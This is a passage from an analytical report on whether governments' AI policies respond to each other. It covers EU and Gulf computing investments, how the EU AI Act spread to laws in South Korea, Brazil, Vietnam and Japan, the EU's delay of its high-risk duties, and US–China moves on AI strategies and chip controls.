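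The Commission had begun its computing programme before Stargate. In January 2024 it presented its "AI factories", which give start-ups and researchers access to public supercomputers, and it announced the first seven that December. In February 2025 it added a €20 billion fund for four "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, roughly four times as many as an AI factory. Stargate might have influenced their size, but AI models were growing quickly and a larger facility was an obvious next step. Von der Leyen spoke of a global race in which others thought Europe was late, but did not mention Stargate.

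The Commission announced the gigafactories within weeks of Stargate but didn't open bidding for them until 30 July 2026, more than 17 months later. By then it planned up to seven. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reports that the Commission hoped to raise over €10 billion from the EU and member states and another €20 billion from private investors. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) puts the amount actually committed at about €1 billion.

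The €109 billion in Macron's AI plan for France was private money, but Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2025) lists it, converted to $117 billion, among examples of governments investing in AI infrastructure, next to a $1.25 billion pledge by India. Anyone who treated these figures as public spending when estimating how governments react to each other would wrongly conclude that France had outspent India 94 to 1 and had reacted to the United States almost immediately.

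### Britain, the Gulf states and India

Britain published its AI Opportunities Action Plan on 13 January 2025, eight days before Stargate was announced. Clingendael reports that the plan included a £2 billion government programme for data centres, supercomputers and other infrastructure. If Britain had published it a month later, many people would have called it a reply to Trump. Britain has since joined Stargate instead of competing with it. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), the policy chapter of the latest AI Index, lists Britain among the countries with a Stargate partnership, along with the UAE, India, South Korea, Norway and Argentina.

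European governments are buying more AI. The AI Index figures imply that they awarded AI contracts worth about $0.4 billion in 2022, $0.7 billion in 2023 and $1.25 billion in 2024. Britain awarded $454 million in 2024, which was 28 percent of its total since 2013, and Germany awarded $207 million, which was 40 percent of its total. Annual awards would also grow in an escalating race, but about 90 percent of the 2024 total was for government bodies, health services and education, which presumably bought AI for their own work. They had a simpler reason to buy more after 2022, since AI products had become much more useful. The figures also end in 2024, before Stargate, and often record a contract's maximum value rather than the amount paid.

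The Gulf states make much larger promises. Saudi Arabia's Project Transcendence includes $100 billion for AI. Yet Stanford HAI counts only three state-backed AI supercomputers in the Middle East and North Africa by 2025. The count excludes planned and purely private machines, so it may understate what the region is building.

The UAE seems to be trying to earn returns abroad and stay on good terms with several suppliers, rather than to keep investment away from its rivals. It promised France up to €50 billion for data centres, hosts a Stargate project, and has a state-backed AI model based on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

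India has 11 state-backed projects to become more self-reliant in AI, the most of any country, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). It added four computing programmes in the first half of 2026, and CNAS links the growth to announcements that followed an AI summit in Delhi in February. France also made its large announcement at a summit it was hosting. Hosts want something to announce, which could explain the timing in both countries even if neither was reacting to a rival.

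### Sovereign AI, investment and prestige

Governments often call these programmes "sovereign AI", which usually means AI that a country can develop and run without depending on foreign suppliers. CNAS counted one such project in January 2023 and 184 across 67 countries by mid-2026. Governments started 51 of them in the second half of 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026. The term appeals partly because it covers several motives. In his speech, for example, Macron offered cheap nuclear electricity to foreign investors, urged European companies to buy European, and called the €109 billion a message of pride.

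Governments that want to depend less on foreign suppliers have more reason to watch those suppliers than to watch what rival governments offer, which they must do if they want to attract firms. CNAS finds that some governments train their own AI models from scratch because they fear losing access to foreign ones. Models trained from scratch now make up about 40 percent of state-backed model projects, and their number has roughly doubled every year.

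Most of these models are too small to compete with the best. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. Smaller models can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss model trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model does this better than one of Meta's models. Switzerland would have had a reason to build Apertus even if no other small country had been building models.

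Governments' willingness to accept foreign-owned data centres suggests that they put investment ahead of independence. These centres bring money and publicity but do much less for independence. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) points out that even a country that owns a facility may depend on a foreign supplier for software, updates and prices. France's minister for AI called the country's data-centre projects a victory for digital sovereignty, though much of the promised money is Emirati, Canadian or Japanese. The EU's gigafactories will run on American chips. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, sells "AI factories" to governments that want sovereign AI, usually in partnership with a local telecoms company. If governments were mainly concerned about dependence, they would probably be more selective about who builds and owns the facilities.

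Prestige explains the announcements of February 2025 better. A government that cares about how it compares with others has good reason to add old pledges, conditional offers and private money into one large number. Von der Leyen described the EU's €10 billion for AI factories as "the largest public investment for AI in the world". Competing for prestige is still a response to rivals, but it costs little because a government can match a rival's headline figure without changing its budget.

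Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues (2026), in *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race*, argue that the pursuit of sovereignty sometimes directly fuels an arms race. They list large investments announced within a single year, including the EU's gigafactory fund and an $8 billion Chinese state fund. But countries could have announced these investments in response to a common shock, such as better AI, rather than to each other. Even in Clancy and Naugle's model, a country whose own demand for computing exceeds its supply will invest in chips and water without an adversary.

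### Matching and specialising

Groupe d'études géopolitiques made the clearest case for matching other countries' computing capacity. It proposed that France should have at least a tenth of American computing capacity for AI, and that Europe should raise its share of the world total from 4 percent to 16 percent by 2030, in line with its share of the world economy. The European target would require 20 gigawatts and €500–700 billion.

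Targets like these build a reaction to other countries into policy. Each new gigawatt in the United States would raise the French target by 0.1 gigawatts. Each new gigawatt outside Europe would raise the European target by 0.19 gigawatts, because 16 percent of the world total equals 19 percent of what other countries have. The two sides would drive each other up without limit only if the United States added more than ten gigawatts for every French one, or the rest of the world more than five for every European one. A smaller power that openly ties its target to a larger one's capacity may spend a great deal, but it's unlikely to start an escalating race.

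Governments outside the United States and China are increasingly investing in the same thing, computing infrastructure. It made up 80 percent of new sovereign AI projects in the first half of 2026, up from 62 percent in the previous six months. Between 2018 and 2025, the number of state-backed AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia rose from 3 to 44, according to Stanford HAI. In East Asia and the Pacific, excluding China, the number roughly quadrupled to 27.

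But much of the European growth came from cooperation. Governments bought many of these machines together through EuroHPC, a joint EU programme. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) reports that one of them, JUPITER, is among the ten most powerful in the world and that another, Alice Recoque in France, is expected in 2027. There is more competition for gigafactories, since there are only seven places and the EU wants member states to contribute their own money. The Netherlands, for example, wants one in South Holland. But the Commission set up this contest and limited the number of winners, so governments have less room to escalate.

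Countries differ in which uses of AI they invest in. Stanford HAI finds that only a few, including Britain, France and Germany, invest heavily in almost every kind of application. Most concentrate on a small number of areas, such as education in Estonia, farming in Argentina and security in Israel. Clingendael says Singapore chooses niches where it can keep an advantage.

Specialising can be a response to rivals. Von der Leyen rejected advice to "run after their strengths" and said Europe should apply AI in industries where it already has data and expertise. That choice gives competitors little reason to spend more. But she announced the gigafactories in the same speech, so the EU is both matching its rivals and specialising.

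Many countries may specialise without considering their rivals. South Korea, which has some of the world's largest shipyards, launched an AI model for shipbuilding in the first half of 2026. It would have had good reason to build one whatever other governments were doing.

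## How AI regulation spreads and why governments weaken it

A government that can't match its neighbour's subsidies for data centres can offer AI companies looser rules instead, at no immediate cost to its budget. If the neighbour loosens its own rules in response, and governments keep undercutting each other, the result is a race to the bottom, in which every government ends up with weaker rules than it would have chosen alone.

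The opposite prediction is that strict rules spread from any market too large for companies to abandon. When this happens with EU rules, scholars call it the Brussels Effect, a term from the legal scholar Anu Bradford. The standard example is the GDPR, the EU's 2018 data protection law.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 provides a way to check both predictions for AI. The Act bans eight practices, such as social scoring. It places duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and requires companies to label deepfakes and tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. Makers of general-purpose models, the large models behind most chatbots, have separate duties. Fines reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide revenue.

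### Two kinds of Brussels Effect

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung tried to forecast the EU AI Act's influence while it was still a draft. They distinguish a de facto effect, in which companies follow EU rules in countries that don't require it, from a de jure effect, in which other governments adopt rules influenced by the EU's. Only the de jure effect is a government response, but the de facto effect can lead to it.

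A company that sells worldwide first decides whether to stay in the EU. If it stays, it must build a version of its product that complies with EU law, and then decide whether to sell that version everywhere or keep a second one for other countries. Siegmann and Anderljung's condition for selling a single version can be written as

$$R_c - V_c > R_n - V_n - F - D$$

All the quantities refer to sales outside the EU. $R_c$ and $R_n$ are the revenues from the compliant and non-compliant versions, and $V_c$ and $V_n$ are the compliance costs that rise with sales. F is the fixed cost of meeting other countries' rules, and D is the cost of maintaining two versions. F appears only on the right because of the simplifying assumption that a product that satisfies EU law satisfies every other law too.

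Suppose a company sells hiring software outside the EU. A version that complies with EU law would earn €100 million there, less €4 million in compliance costs. A version that doesn't comply would earn €103 million, but maintaining it as a second version would cost €10 million. The company makes €96 million with one version and €93 million with two, so it sells the compliant version everywhere, including to employers in Chicago. For a chatbot, the only difference between versions may be a notice on the screen. Maintaining two versions then costs almost nothing, and the company will drop the notice outside the EU if it puts off even a few customers.

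Siegmann and Anderljung list five conditions that favour a de facto effect:

- The EU market is large, and multinational companies serve it.
- EU rules are stricter than those elsewhere in at least some respects.
- The EU has the expertise to write workable rules and the means to enforce them.
- Customers and companies don't react much to the higher costs.
- Making two versions costs more than selling the compliant one everywhere.

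They thought AI met most of these conditions, since the EU accounted for 5 to 20 percent of world spending on it. But the draft's strictest duties applied to only an estimated 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market, and many of the uses they covered were in government or in mainly national industries. They therefore expected a de facto effect for medical devices and for software that manages workers, but little effect for credit scoring or policing.

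Another government might adopt rules like the EU's for four reasons. It might see the EU's law as a good blueprint, which would be learning if the law's results were already known and emulation if they weren't. The EU might promote its rules through international bodies. Companies that already comply might lobby for the same rules at home, so that local competitors bear the same costs. Or the EU might make trade or some other benefit conditional on similar rules, which comes close to coercion. Siegmann and Anderljung thought governments were most likely to use the law as a blueprint, and that the US federal government was unlikely to adopt similar rules. They also warned that a similar law elsewhere is not enough to show a Brussels Effect.

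### Companies that cite the AI Act

The best available figures on the de facto effect come from a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies, which Hajdari (2026) reports for Euronews in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*. Of the companies that cite the AI Act in their governance disclosures, 47 percent are headquartered outside the EU. The Foundation interprets this as a visible but not yet broad Brussels Effect.

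The 47 percent is a share of a small group. Only 13 percent of the companies have a formal framework for governing AI, and 53 percent of those cite the Act. About 96 of the companies that cite it are based outside the EU, or 3 percent of the total. About a third of these 96 are American.

Many of the 96 may simply be obeying the law. The Act applies to foreign companies whose systems are used in the EU, so a Californian company that mentions it may be describing its European business. Hajdari also reports that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have aligned with parts of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models to keep their access to the European market. This would be a de facto effect only if they also applied the same practices to customers elsewhere. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* (2026), an opinion article in The Brussels Times, also distinguishes influence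 from impact.

A better test would compare the same hiring software in Paris and Chicago, but it would be premature. The duties for high-risk systems, where Siegmann and Anderljung expected the strongest effect, don't apply until December 2027.

### Four laws beside the EU's

The de jure forecast is easier to check, since several governments have written AI laws since 2022.

| Law | Similar to the AI Act | Different from the AI Act | Status |
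|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Extra duties for listed sensitive uses, labels for AI-generated content | No banned uses, very low fines | In force since January 2026, most fines deferred |
| Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 | Banned uses, high-risk uses, substantial fines | Payment for copyright holders whose work trains AI | Passed the Senate in December 2024, then went to the Chamber of Deputies |
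| Vietnam's AI law | Risk levels, checks on high-risk systems, labels | Three levels instead of four, more industrial policy | In force since March 2026 |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | General aims such as transparency | No risk levels, bans or penalties | In force since 2025 |

South Korea was the first jurisdiction outside the EU to pass a comprehensive AI law, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025). Most of the law's duties apply to "high-impact" AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table* (2025) shows that the Korean and EU lists of sensitive uses both include hiring, education, biometrics in policing, essential services and infrastructure. Providers in both places must manage risks, keep documents and ensure human oversight.

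The highest Korean fine is 30 million won, about $21,000, while the EU's top fixed amount is more than 1,700 times as large. But *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that the Korean science minister can also order a company to stop or correct a violation, so a provider without the required safeguards could have to withdraw its product until it has them.

Lee Hae-min, the lawmaker who proposed the term "high-impact AI", wanted a law "positioned between Europe and the U.S.", according to Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Lee Haemin, who proposed 'High-Impact AI', says "Regulation must be practical"*. Lee said that the uses covered by "high-impact" and the EU's "high-risk" were not very different, and defended the absence of banned uses by saying "you cannot regulate imagination". This is good evidence that a drafter knew the EU's model and both borrowed and departed from it.

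Lee also remarked that Europeans were asking why no large technology companies had emerged there. His remark may reflect competition more than learning from the EU's results, because Europe's shortage of technology giants long predates the AI Act, which had hardly begun to apply. Korea may have been trying to avoid a reputation that might put off investors.

Specialists disagree about whether the Korean law shows the Brussels Effect. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, from an association of privacy professionals, describes the law as following the EU and Colorado. An earlier article, IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation on the map*, quotes an analyst, Hays, who sees no Brussels Effect because the law deals with more immediate concerns, such as labelling. The two views may concern different questions, since the law's categories probably draw partly on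 the EU's but its penalties clearly don't.

Brazil's bill is closer to the EU original. It bans some uses, regulates others as high-risk and sets fines of up to 50 million reais or 2 percent of revenue. A commission of jurists wrote the first version in 2022, when the EU's proposal was the most developed model available, and the Senate commissioned a study of AI rules in more than 30 countries. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) classifies Brazil, Canada and the EU as covering both particular uses of AI and the technology itself, and China and the United States as concentrating on the technology.

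Vietnam's National Assembly passed its AI law in December 2025. The law sorts systems into high, medium and low risk, and gives existing systems at least a year to comply. Officials seem to have consulted the EU, South Korean and Japanese laws together, so some European ideas may have reached Vietnam through South Korea's law. An event-history model that linked Vietnam only to the EU would not capture this indirect influence.

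Japan's AI law shows that a government can study the EU's example and reject it. The expert panel that prepared the law reviewed the EU's AI Act among other foreign rules. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes the Japanese law as relying on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure. The law lets the government publicly expose a company that misuses AI, but not fine it.

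*Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, concludes that the AI Act has inspired few similar laws. It names Peru, which has two AI laws modelled on the EU's, as the main exception, and found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. That count seems too low now that Vietnam's law is in force, and it depends on how much of the EU's law a country must copy to be included. These cases suggest that the idea of sorting AI by risk has spread further than the bans and large fines. Siegmann and Anderljung were therefore roughly right about the blueprint, and right that the US federal government wouldn't follow it.

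Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, describes an alternative in which the AI Act is one approach among several and governments adjust their rules as they learn from each other. The Korean law fits this description better than it fits the idea of a global standard set by the EU. But governments need results to learn from, and South Korea's duties for high-impact AI took effect 22 months before the EU's equivalent duties will, so for now the EU has more to learn from South Korea's experience than the reverse.

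### Why the EU delayed its own rules

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, and the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

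Many observers linked the delay to competition. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that supporters spoke of "simplification" and "protecting Europe's competitiveness". Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and was disappointed by the changes, calling them "more cosmetic than real".

A more ordinary explanation for the postponement is that the rules weren't ready to apply. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following technical standards, which the Commission requested from the European standards bodies in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated), the standards bodies missed a first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August. They published one of the standards in October 2026 and are still working on the rest. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*,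 one reason for the postponement was to have standards and guidelines in place first.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, also lobbied for a two-year pause. The Commission refused that month but proposed a delay in November. In between, the standards bodies missed their second deadline and President Trump threatened new tariffs over foreign digital rules. The dates alone therefore don't show whether the Commission changed its position because it had learned that the rules were hard to apply, or because of lobbying or coercion.

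The EU's delay covers every stand-alone high-risk use, which suggests that the main problem was the missing standards rather than a fear that AI companies would leave. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists law enforcement among the postponed duties, along with hiring and credit. Police forces can't move abroad, so a delay meant mainly to keep companies in the EU would probably have left the law enforcement rules alone.

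The EU kept to its plan to start enforcing the duties for general-purpose models in August 2026, a year after they began to apply. American pressure should have led the EU to relax these duties, since most of the leading companies that make the models are American. The amending law even gave the Commission's AI Office more power to enforce the Act and added new prohibitions, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. These prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026.

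Competition may still have played a smaller role. The missing standards explain why the EU needed more time, but not why it chose 16 months, and worries about competitiveness may have made members of the Parliament more willing to grant the delay. The delay weakens one of Siegmann and Anderljung's conditions for a Brussels Effect. They expected the EU's expertise to produce workable rules before anyone else did, but the EU wrote only the law early, not the standards companies needed to follow it.

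### Proposals that Canada and Australia dropped

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have regulated "high-impact" systems. The government introduced it in June 2022 as part of a larger bill and said it intended the rules to work with the EU's. On 6 January 2025, Prime Minister Trudeau announced his resignation and suspended Parliament, which ended all unfinished bills, including this one.

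The timing has a domestic explanation. The new American administration's revocation of President Biden's executive order on AI can't have been the cause, because it came two weeks later. The bill was already in trouble, with critics complaining that the government had consulted too few people and left too much to later regulations.

Canada's later decision not to revive the bill is more plausibly a response to competition. By mid-2025 the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, was saying that Canada had overemphasised warnings and regulation and should concentrate on AI's economic benefits. American policy had changed by then, and a strict Canadian law might have driven companies to the United States. But Canada also had a new prime minister with his own economic programme, who might have made the same choice anyway.

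In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, including testing, human oversight and record-keeping. It dropped the idea of a separate law in its National AI Plan of December 2025, and now relies on existing laws and a new AI safety institute.

Between the two documents, in August 2025, the government's economic adviser, the Productivity Commission, recommended pausing the guardrails until a review had shown where existing laws fell short. This could count as learning, but it drew on economic reasoning and the state of Australian law rather than on the results of guardrails elsewhere, which didn't exist yet. Business groups had made similar arguments. The plan also aims to attract investment in data centres, so competition may have contributed. To find out how much, one would need to know whether officials believed the guardrails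 would drive companies abroad, and which countries they had in mind.

### Pressure from Washington

Other governments might weaken their rules because they fear losing companies to the United States, which is competition, or because they fear American punishment for keeping strict rules, which is coercion. The United States has given them reason to fear both. When it revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, it removed reporting duties for developers of the largest models and became a more attractive place to build them. In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and regulations, and in August he threatened to impose tariffs and limit chip exports to countries that kept such measures.

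Most of this pressure concerned digital taxes and rules for online platforms. For example, in a joint statement with the United States in November 2025, South Korea committed not to discriminate against American companies in network fees and platform rules. The statement did not mention South Korea's AI Basic Act. A government might still weaken an AI law to avoid becoming the next target, but it would have little reason to say so publicly.

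On 11 February 2025, the Commission published a work programme that withdrew its proposal for an AI liability directive, which would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. Vice President Vance spoke against heavy regulation at the Paris summit the same day. His speech didn't cause the withdrawal, which some commentators saw as a concession, because the Commission must have prepared the programme before he spoke. The Commission said it withdrew the proposal because member states and the Parliament weren't likely to agree, though officials already knew what the new administration thought of such rules.

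South Korea's deferral of fines has a similar timing problem. In September 2025 the science ministry announced a grace period that it said would have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium" (Min, *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*). The Commission formally proposed its own delay two months later, so South Korea wasn't following the EU, although European companies had been asking for a pause since the summer.

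Min regards the Korean law as largely an empty shell. For instance, the extra safety duties for the most powerful models apply only above a training-compute threshold ten times the EU's. But the ministry refused when companies asked it to suspend the duties, according to Yoo (2025) in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the US International Trade Administration's advice to exporters, says fines will generally be deferred for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life.

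Since then, Korean lawmakers have proposed both tightening and relaxing the law. 안 (2026) counts nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026 in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, a report for the Korean news site iNews24. One would let the state designate and control models that threaten national security, and another would add software that assigns work to employees to the list of high-impact uses. A third would relax the law by exempting simple photo editing from the labelling rules. The reported reasons for these bills are domestic, including new cyber threats and the burden on companies. If South Korea were in a race to the bottom, one would expect fewer proposals to tighten the law.

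### AI laws in American states

No study has separated these mechanisms for national AI laws, but one has tried to explain how AI laws spread among American states. *Regulating AI in State Governments* (2026) combines an analysis of legislation on the security of AI in state agencies with a dyadic diffusion model. The model uses pairs of states to estimate whether one is more likely to adopt a policy that the other already has if, for example, they share a border or the adopting state is rich.

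The study found that economic capacity and institutional professionalism drove adoption and that geographic proximity did not. A professional legislature typically has full-time members and its own research staff, so it can write a technical law, or find and adapt one from across the country, without needing a neighbour's example.

Fifty states form 2,450 ordered pairs, but each state appears in 98 of them, so the pairs aren't independent evidence. If a study compares pairs without allowing for this, its results will look more certain than they are.

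Proximity might matter between countries even though it doesn't between American states. The states share a language, a constitution and national associations of legislators that circulate model bills, so a state can learn from a distant one almost as easily as from a neighbour. Countries differ more in all these respects. Neighbouring countries also often trade heavily with each other or belong to the same bloc, and in the EU they are bound by the same AI Act.

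There is also little reason to expect neighbouring states to compete over security laws for their own agencies' AI, because tightening those laws doesn't drive companies across the border. The finding on proximity therefore provides almost no evidence for or against a race to the bottom in rules for private companies. A better test would look at laws on hiring software in states that compete for the same employers, whether or not they share a border.

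The finding about capacity is more likely to hold internationally. Writing and enforcing an AI law takes specialists, and their supply varies more between countries than between American states. CEPA reports that analysts doubt whether Peru has enough oversight to make its laws work. Even in South Korea, lawyers were still complaining in November 2026, ten months after the country's AI law took effect, that it was unclear who had to do what (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, ZDNet Korea).

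### Whether this is a race to the bottom

Among the cases here, the clearest example of a government removing binding duties already in force is the United States in January 2025, after a change of president. Canada and Australia dropped proposals, as the European Commission did with its proposed liability directive. The EU postponed duties that had not yet begun and added prohibitions, while South Korea and Vietnam brought new duties into force.

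This is closer to what scholars of trade and environmental policy call regulatory chill, in which governments hesitate to introduce strict rules that their competitors lack. It isn't yet a race to the bottom, because governments aren't repeatedly cutting rules in response to each other's cuts. Lee's wish for a law between the European and American models is an example of chill, and Canada's failure to revive its bill may be another. Chill is hard to measure because it consists mostly of laws that nobody proposed, so these cases may understate the influence of competition.

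The EU's next deadline will be a better test of why it delays its AI rules than the last one was. If the standards are ready by December 2027 and the EU postpones the high-risk duties again, it can't blame missing standards, and competition, lobbying or American pressure will be much more plausible explanations. If other governments then cite the second delay when they weaken duties already in force, that would start a race to the bottom.

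## Whether the United States and China answer each other's moves

The United States and China have more reason to watch each other's AI policies than any other two governments. Both have published enough plans, orders and export rules for an outsider to compare dates and wording. The table lists five pairs of moves in which the later one looks like a response to the earlier one, and gives a domestic reason for each later move.

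| Earlier move | Later move | Gap | Domestic reason for the later move |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reports on AI, October 2016 | China's AI plan, July 2017 | 9 months | Slower growth, an ageing population, earlier Chinese plans |
| China's AI plan, July 2017 | American AI Initiative, February 2019 | 19 months | Calls from experts and officials for a national strategy |
| US chip controls, October 2022 | China's third state chip fund, May 2024 | 19 months | A chip programme dating from 2014 |
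| DeepSeek's R1 model, January 2025 | US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | 6 months | A new president's order with a 180-day deadline |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | China's global AI governance plan, July 2025 | 3 days | An annual conference in Shanghai |

Every later move has a plausible domestic cause, so the order of events is weak evidence that the two countries are answering each other. The documents' wording and drafting history are better evidence.

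### The American reports of 2016 and China's plan of 2017

On 12 October 2016 the Obama administration published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the National Science and Technology Council, along with a companion plan for federal research. The council recommended monitoring AI abroad to get early warning of changes that might require a new American policy. The report said American officials had discussed AI with the governments of Japan, South Korea, Germany, Poland, Britain and Italy, but it did not list China.

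The companion plan, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, came from NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research. It noted that the United States no longer published the most papers on deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI. But it focused mainly on research that American companies would neglect because it took too long to pay off.

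China's State Council, the country's cabinet, completed its own plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July, nine months after the American documents appeared. That was long enough to study them and write a reply. Metz (2018), in *As China marches forward on artificial intelligence, US is silent*, quotes Elsa Kania, who helped to translate the Chinese plan, as calling the American documents "seemingly the impetus" for China's strategy. Metz adds that both governments wanted to train more specialists, recruit abroad and persuade companies to share data.

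The Chinese drafters knew about foreign strategies. They warned that "the world's major developed countries" were introducing AI plans and trying to seize the initiative, but didn't name the United States in this passage (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017).

But Chinese AI policy was already well under way. *How China is preparing for an AI-powered Future* (He, 2017) traces it to a 2006 science plan that gave priority to smart sensors and robots. In April 2016 three Chinese agencies issued a plan for the robot industry. In May, five months before the American reports, four agencies issued the *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* (translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre). It carried out a 2015 State Council policy and was meant to "cultivate new momentum for economic development".

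Some of the 2017 plan's technical content also seems to come from Chinese scientists. *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016) lists five areas as keywords: big data, crowd intelligence, cross-media systems, hybrids of human and machine intelligence, and autonomous systems. The State Council named the same five, allowing for translation, in its goals for 2020. The American plan divides AI differently, into fields such as perception, reasoning and robotics. Such a specific match is good evidence that the State Council borrowed from Chinese scientists. Pan's article appeared only two months after the American reports, which would have left little time for them to influence it.

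Another possible cause is the victory of AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, over the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. It came two months before both China's three-year plan and the White House's decision to set up a working group on AI, so both governments may have been reacting to it. Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute points out that the State Council released its plan less than two months after AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie. That later match can't have caused the decision to write the plan, because China's science minister had announced one in March 2017, two months before the match.

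The American reports therefore probably didn't lead China to adopt an AI policy, but they may have helped to raise its status. China's 2016 plan came from a few agencies and covered three years, while the 2017 plan came from the State Council and ran to 2030. The 2017 plan aimed for a core AI industry worth over 150 billion yuan in 2020 and over 1 trillion in 2030. Officials who favoured the larger plan could have used the American example to win support for it, but only internal drafts or minutes would show whether they did.

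### China's plan and the American AI Initiative

The Chinese plan quickly alarmed American analysts. In December 2017, CNAS's *China Is On a Whole-of-Nation Push for AI* (2017) called on the United States to match it. The White House did not act for another 14 months. Metz reported in February 2018 that experts were still waiting for direction, and that the administration's budget proposal would have cut federal funding for science and technology research by 15 percent. Michael Kratsios, then acting head of the White House science office, replied that AI had been a priority "since Day 1".

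Spending figures don't settle whether the United States was responding to China. The Obama administration counted about $1.1 billion of unclassified federal research on AI in 2015. The Trump administration put the 2017 figure at $3 billion but warned that it might have counted differently. If the two figures are comparable, federal spending nearly tripled, and most of the increase must have come before China published its plan or soon after.

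The New York Times reported in August 2018 that Defense Secretary Jim Mattis had sent President Trump a memo in May asking for a national AI strategy and arguing that the United States was not keeping pace with China and others. The memo is fairly good evidence of influence because it was internal, though Mattis was arguing for a policy he wanted.

Trump launched the American AI Initiative on 11 February 2019 with *Executive Order 13859*. He referred in it to "strategic competitors and adversarial nations" but did not name China. He told agencies to treat AI as a research priority and to budget an amount "appropriate for this prioritization", without giving a figure. Agencies also had to open more data to researchers, work on technical standards and favour AI in existing fellowships.

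In the part of the order that most clearly concerns China, Trump asked for an action plan, possibly classified, to stop competitors from acquiring American AI technology. But this worry was older than the Chinese plan. A brief by He, published in June 2017, describes a warning in a study for the Defense Department that Chinese investment in American start-ups could strengthen China's armed forces.

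China's plan probably contributed to the American one, since Mattis and outside experts both used it to argue for a strategy. But the American response came slowly and brought little new money. The United States may also have been emulating other governments, because many of them already had an AI strategy by then and it did not, despite having the leading AI industry.

### Chip controls and China's drive for self-reliance

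On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration required licences for selling China advanced AI chips and the tools for making them, and tightened the rules a year later. Officials gave China's military modernisation as a reason. Three weeks before the first controls, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that America should keep "as large of a lead as possible". The controls responded to the general level of Chinese technology rather than to any particular Chinese plan.

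China's chip programme is much older than the American controls. Its two largest contract chipmakers date from the 1990s and 2000, and in 2014 the government set out to lead in every major part of the industry by 2030. But Chan told a congressional committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) that American restrictions "kicked China's semiconductor efforts into high gear". He was referring to the 2022 and 2023 rules and to the first Trump administration's measures, which cut Huawei off from its Taiwanese chipmaker and kept the most advanced Dutch chipmaking machines out of China.

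China's state chip funds only partly fit this account. China set up the first in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, a second in 2019 with 204 billion, and a third in May 2024 with 344 billion, or about $47 billion. The funds came five years apart, so a third was due in 2024 with or without American controls, but the controls may explain why it was so much larger.

Market shares are also ambiguous evidence of a Chinese government response. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, and by 2025 Chinese companies had nearly 41 percent, about half of it Huawei's. Even if Beijing had done nothing, companies that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips would have bought more Chinese ones.

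China's response is clearer where it targets the technologies that the controls restrict. The controls cover machines for etching, depositing and printing layers on silicon, and the Chinese government is supporting domestic makers of all three kinds. According to Chan, a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the type of printing machine that China can't import, though commercial use is probably years away. China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" in fields that include semiconductors. A government interested only in economic growth would have less reason to reproduce nearly the whole supply chain, including parts that foreign firms make better and more cheaply.

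The clearest case of retaliation came two years after the first controls. On 2 December 2024 the United States extended its export controls to more chipmaking tools, to the fast memory used in AI chips and to about 140 more companies, most of them Chinese. The next day China's commerce ministry banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and military equipment. Such a policy takes more than a day to design, but China had required licences for exporting gallium and germanium since August 2023, so officials could prepare a ban in advance. No domestic problem explains why the ministry would stop exports only to the United States, or why it would do so that day.

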